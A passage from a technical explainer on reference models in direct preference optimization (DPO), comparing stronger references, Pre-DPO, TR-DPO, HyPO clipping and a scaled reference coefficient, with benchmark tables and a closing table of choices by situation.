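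| Policy | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 (0.01) | 20.25 (1) | 15.37 (0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 (0.02) | 7.85 (1) | 11.17 (1) |

The Mistral policy gained four points from the related reference. Four of the five β values tried with this reference gave scores above 16.25, so the result doesn't depend on a single setting. With the same reference, Tulu 2 ended below its starting score, and it degenerated at β = 0.1 and lower.

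Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, which they suggest depends on similarities such as a shared architecture or pretraining data. The Mistral models fit this explanation. Tulu 2 provides weaker evidence because it descends from Llama 2, not Llama 3, and its 0.7-point gain from the Llama 3 reference is smaller than the likely standard error. Liu and colleagues had no way to measure compatibility beforehand. They considered the KL divergence between the models but expected estimates of it to be too noisy.

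The two Llama-family models use different tokenizers. This works because the loss depends only on the log-probability of each whole response, which each model can compute with its own tokens.

The best β was much larger with a suitable stronger reference because, under the formula for the optimal policy, a large β keeps the policy close to the reference. That closeness helps when the reference is already better than the model being trained, but holds training back when the reference is the model one wants to improve.

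Training towards a stronger reference therefore partly copies it, and the best Mistral policy still scored slightly below its reference (20.25 against 20.55). Someone who already has a stronger model of the same size could use it directly or start DPO from it. The method would be more valuable if a large reference reliably improved a small policy, but Llama 3 70B Instruct did not do that here.

Combining several references seems even less promising. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model of 0.5 billion parameters with seven references of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from five model families. On one of the two datasets, six of the seven references alone gave higher preference accuracy than any mixture. On the other, only one mixture beat the single references, by a small margin, and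 some mixtures failed with numerical errors.

They also found that it mattered little which single reference they used, and concluded that the reference is mainly a check on grammatical coherence. Their experiment can't establish this, because they measured how often the policy gave the chosen response the higher average log-probability per token and did not evaluate any text it generated. They also trained on only 5,000 pairs, in 100 or 200 steps, which gave the choice of reference little time to affect the policy. Their result doesn't contradict the degeneration of Tulu 2, which a measure like theirs could have missed.

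### Using the trained policy to train again

Pan and colleagues' method, Pre-DPO, gets a better reference without an outside model. They first train the SFT model with DPO or SimPO and use the result only as a "guiding" reference. They then return to the original SFT model and train it on the same pairs, using DPO with this reference.

The pairs now start with different weights. At β = 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 20 nats in the first run starts the second run with a weight of 0.73, and a pair whose margin fell by 20 nats starts at 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned and less to those that conflicted with the rest of the data. Pan and colleagues think the pairs with high weights are easier to learn.

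These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

All eight comparisons favour Pre-DPO, by 2.5 points on average. Some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance, but their consistency is good evidence of a real effect. Responses did not become much longer.

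Pre-DPO needs two training runs, so Pan and colleagues also compared it with two epochs of ordinary DPO. The Llama base model scored 11.0 after two epochs of DPO and 12.5 with Pre-DPO, and the instruct model scored 35.2 and 39.3, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

They then split UltraFeedback in half and trained a guiding reference on each half. When trained on the first half, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 11.6 with ordinary DPO, 13.9 with the guide trained on the same half and 12.9 with the guide trained on the other half. On the second half the scores were, in the same order, 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, which are too close to distinguish. The guide probably works better on pairs it has already trained on, but this evidence is weak.

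Liu and colleagues had tried essentially the same procedure a year earlier, using their best DPO-trained Mistral model as the reference and training again from the SFT model. The score rose only from about 16.2 to 16.75, and the best β rose from 0.01 to 1. Pan and colleagues also found that Pre-DPO generally needs a larger β than DPO, with best values between 0.05 and 0.2, compared with 0.005 to 0.05 for DPO. It is therefore worth tuning β again for the second run.

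### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference while the policy trains. Their method, TR-DPO (for "trust region"), has two forms. The soft update mixes the policy's parameters into the reference's after every training step:

π_ref ← α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref

Here α is between 0 and 1, and α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. The hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps and leaves the reference unchanged in between.

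Copying the policy into the reference keeps pairs from losing their influence by returning every pair's weight to 0.5. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that the curvature of the DPO loss vanishes as margins grow. They suggest that this makes it hard for a policy to recover once the chosen responses have started to lose probability. DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty, so the explanation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, that the penalty grows until it dominates the loss, is wrong. A growing log-ratio on the chosen response reduces both the loss and the pair's weight.

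The hard update can move the policy much further. Suppose again that a step with full weight widens one pair's margin by 1 nat, at β = 0.1. With a fixed reference, the margin grows by 46 nats in 1,000 steps. If the trainer resets the reference every 100 steps, the margin grows by about 22 nats in each interval, or 220 in total.

The soft update keeps the reference even closer to the policy. At α = 0.6, the reference's margin stays only about a third of a nat behind the policy's, assuming that the reference's log-probabilities move in proportion to its parameters. The weight then never falls below 0.49, so the loss behaves almost like the unweighted objective that produced the repeated "when" in the DPO paper. Pan and colleagues similarly warn that frequent updates make the weights more uniform and weaken the reference's constraint on the policy. The learning rate and the number of steps then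 have to limit the policy's drift.

TR-DPO still outperformed ordinary DPO in the reported experiments. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft updates worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, and a hard update every 512 steps gave significant gains on both dialogue and summarisation. TR-DPO raised the win rate by 8.4% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model on summarisation, and by 9.5 points for Llama 3 on general instructions.

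The team also measured how far the 2.8-billion-parameter model had moved from the original SFT model. At the same KL divergence, GPT-4 rated the versions with reference updates higher on qualities such as coherence, correctness and helpfulness. This suggests that moving far from the SFT model isn't harmful in itself. But the ratings covered only 150 provocative prompts, so they provide little evidence about mathematics or knowledge.

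In a small artificial problem, ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the training data, while both kinds of reference update reduced the probability of such sequences. The explanation is less certain than the result. For a single pair, the reference affects only the size of the gradient step, so resetting it can't by itself make the policy raise the chosen response's probability. Any such benefit must come from how the gradients of different pairs combine.

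Yuan and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO on two Mistral models and two Llama 3 models. After correction for length, TR-DPO beat DPO by 1.4 and 2.3 points on the Mistral models and by 5.8 and 7.5 points on the Llama 3 models. These gains are useful evidence because the researchers were proposing a competing method and had no stake in TR-DPO doing well.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, TRL departs from the original method by mixing the policy into the reference at fixed intervals instead of after every step. An α of 0.6 therefore changes the reference much more slowly than in the original method, so the published values don't carry over. According to Hugging Face's documentation, reference updates also can't be combined with stored log-probabilities, which belong to the old reference, or with adapter training that keeps no separate reference model. As with several rounds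 of DPO, the KL divergence to monitor is the one from the original SFT model.

### Ignoring the reference when it ranks a pair wrongly

In HyPO (Hybrid-DPO), Yuan and colleagues keep the reference fixed but ignore it on pairs where it favours the rejected response. In their example, β = 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin is −1. The policy has improved on the reference by 2 nats, so DPO gives the pair a weight of σ(−2) = 0.119. DPO therefore nearly stops training on the pair, even though the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

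HyPO replaces the reference margin with zero whenever it is negative:

L = −log σ( β( Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref) ) )

In the example, the weight rises to σ(1) = 0.731. The loss equals DPO's when the reference favours the chosen response and the bare loss otherwise.

Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues computed reference margins on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama 3 8B. The margin was negative in about 45% of pairs even for a version already trained with SimPO, so a stronger reference reduces the number of affected pairs but still leaves many.

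Premature satisfaction is a fault only if the policy should give the whole chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, and the derivation of DPO doesn't require that. A negative reference margin may reflect length or rare wording as easily as a wrong preference. Yuan and colleagues argue that generation depends on the policy's probabilities alone, but ordinary sampling never compares complete responses, and the same objection applies to SimPO's similar argument.

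The benchmark results are nevertheless strong. HyPO beat DPO, SimPO and six other methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with all four models, and its average relative improvement over DPO was 41.2%. This figure overstates the effect of the change to the loss, because those runs also used a SimPO-trained reference and required an extra margin of 10 nats. The ablations for the Llama 3 8B base model separate the three parts:

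| Method | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| SimPO | 30.7 | 26.2 |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| HyPO, clipping and extra margin | 29.3 | 27.1 |
| HyPO, clipping and SimPO-trained reference | 33.2 | 32.5 |
| HyPO, all three | 34.7 | 33.6 |

Clipping the reference margin at zero accounts for 4.5 of the 10.4 points gained over DPO after the length correction. On its own, clipping beats DPO but not SimPO on that measure. Most of the remaining gain comes from the better reference. The paper has no run that uses the SimPO-trained reference without clipping (Pre-DPO), so it isn't clear how much clipping adds once the reference is better.

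The run with clipping only is the clearest test, because it used the same SFT model, learning rate and β as the DPO run. Its policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 60.4% of held-out pairs, against 55.9% for DPO, and its responses won 55.9% of direct comparisons. The two runs took almost the same time to train, 7.1 and 7.2 hours. Adding a small likelihood term to DPO instead of clipping raised the length-corrected score to only 26.1.

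HyPO probably brings back part of the bare loss's preference for long responses. In the pair with 60 and 20 tokens, the reference margin is −66 nats if the longer response is the chosen one, and HyPO sets it to zero. At β = 0.1, the pair then starts with a weight of 0.9986, compared with 0.5 if the shorter response is the chosen one. Consistent with this, HyPO raised the Mistral instruct model's raw win rate from 31.4 to 47.9, but its length-corrected rate only from 35.1 to 38.9. A smaller β, such as the 0.01 used in the clipping-only run, reduces the imbalance.

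Yuan and colleagues also state that HyPO maintains or improves performance on all the general tasks they tested, but it lowered the starting model's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems for all four models, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. DPO scored higher than HyPO on GSM8K for three of the four. HyPO did raise each starting model's average over six benchmarks.

The HyPO paper acknowledges that wrong labels are another risk. If a labeller picked the worse response and the reference favours the better one, DPO soon reduces the pair's weight, while HyPO keeps training the policy on the wrong label.

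### Scaling the reference's influence

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, gives the reference margin its own coefficient. In the present notation, with c for the new coefficient, the loss is

L = −log σ( βΔ_θ − cΔ_ref )

Setting c = β gives DPO, and c = 0 gives the bare loss. Values in between reduce the reference's influence on every pair, whereas HyPO removes it from some pairs and leaves it unchanged on others.

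Cho's reason is that two references can rank all responses identically but differ in confidence. Raising every probability to a power and rescaling multiplies Δ_ref by the exponent without changing any ranking. If only the ranking matters, the size of Δ_ref is arbitrary and should be tunable. In the RLHF derivation the size does matter, because it determines how strongly the penalty favours one response over another. But Cho's loss also fits that derivation, because it is DPO with a reference proportional to π_ref^(c/β), which is flatter than π_ref when c is between 0 and β.

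HyPO has no such equivalent. If labellers choose each response in a pair equally often, the HyPO loss is lowest at half the reference's margin, because the reference counts when labellers choose the response it favours and not when they choose the other. Cho's loss has the same minimum at c = β/2. The two methods still treat individual pairs very differently at the start of training, as the example pair shows at β = 0.1:

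| Loss | Weight if the 60-token response is chosen | Weight if the 20-token response is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, c = β | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cho's loss, c = 0.9β | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Cho's loss, c = β/2 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| HyPO | 0.9986 | 0.50 |
| Bare loss, c = 0 | 0.9986 | 0.0014 |

Halving the coefficient c restores most of the bare loss's imbalance between long and short responses. With raw log-probabilities and large differences in length, c would have to stay close to β to avoid this imbalance. A value above β reverses it and favours short responses.

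With the ordinary DPO loss, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference begins learning immediately. Cho, who reports no experiments, argues that such a policy learns almost nothing from DPO at first, but this is true of a variant he analyses, whose loss is zero once the policy's margin reaches the reference's.

### Choices by situation

The table is for developers who have decided to train with DPO or a close variant. The scores are from AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction.

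| Situation | Choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An SFT model exists and writes text like the pairs | A frozen copy of it | Standard practice; all pairs start with equal weight |
| The pairs come from elsewhere and the chosen responses are better than the model's own | Fine-tune on the chosen responses first, then copy the result | Advice in the DPO paper, which did not test the step separately |
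| Memory is short | Store the log-probabilities, or switch the adapter off | Same loss as with a second model, apart from rounding; confirm with the 0.693 check |
| A stronger, closely related model is available | Try it as the reference with β up to 1, and compare with using it directly | 20.25 against 16.25 for one policy, but the reference itself scored 20.55 |
| The stronger model is unrelated | Keep the SFT model unless a short trial is clearly better | Tulu 2 scored 7.85 against 10.46 with one such reference, and 11.17 with another |
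| There is computing time for a second run | Pre-DPO, with β tuned again | Average gain of 2.5 points in eight comparisons; 0.5 in an earlier, similar test |
| Pairs lose their influence before responses stop improving | TR-DPO, while monitoring the KL divergence from the original SFT model | Gains of 1.4 to 7.5 points in a test by other researchers; the reference no longer limits total drift |
| The reference ranks many pairs wrongly and the labels are reliable | HyPO's clipping, while monitoring length and mathematics | Gain of 4.5 points from clipping alone, on one model |
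| The reference seems overconfident | Cho's coefficient, slightly below β | Theoretical argument only |
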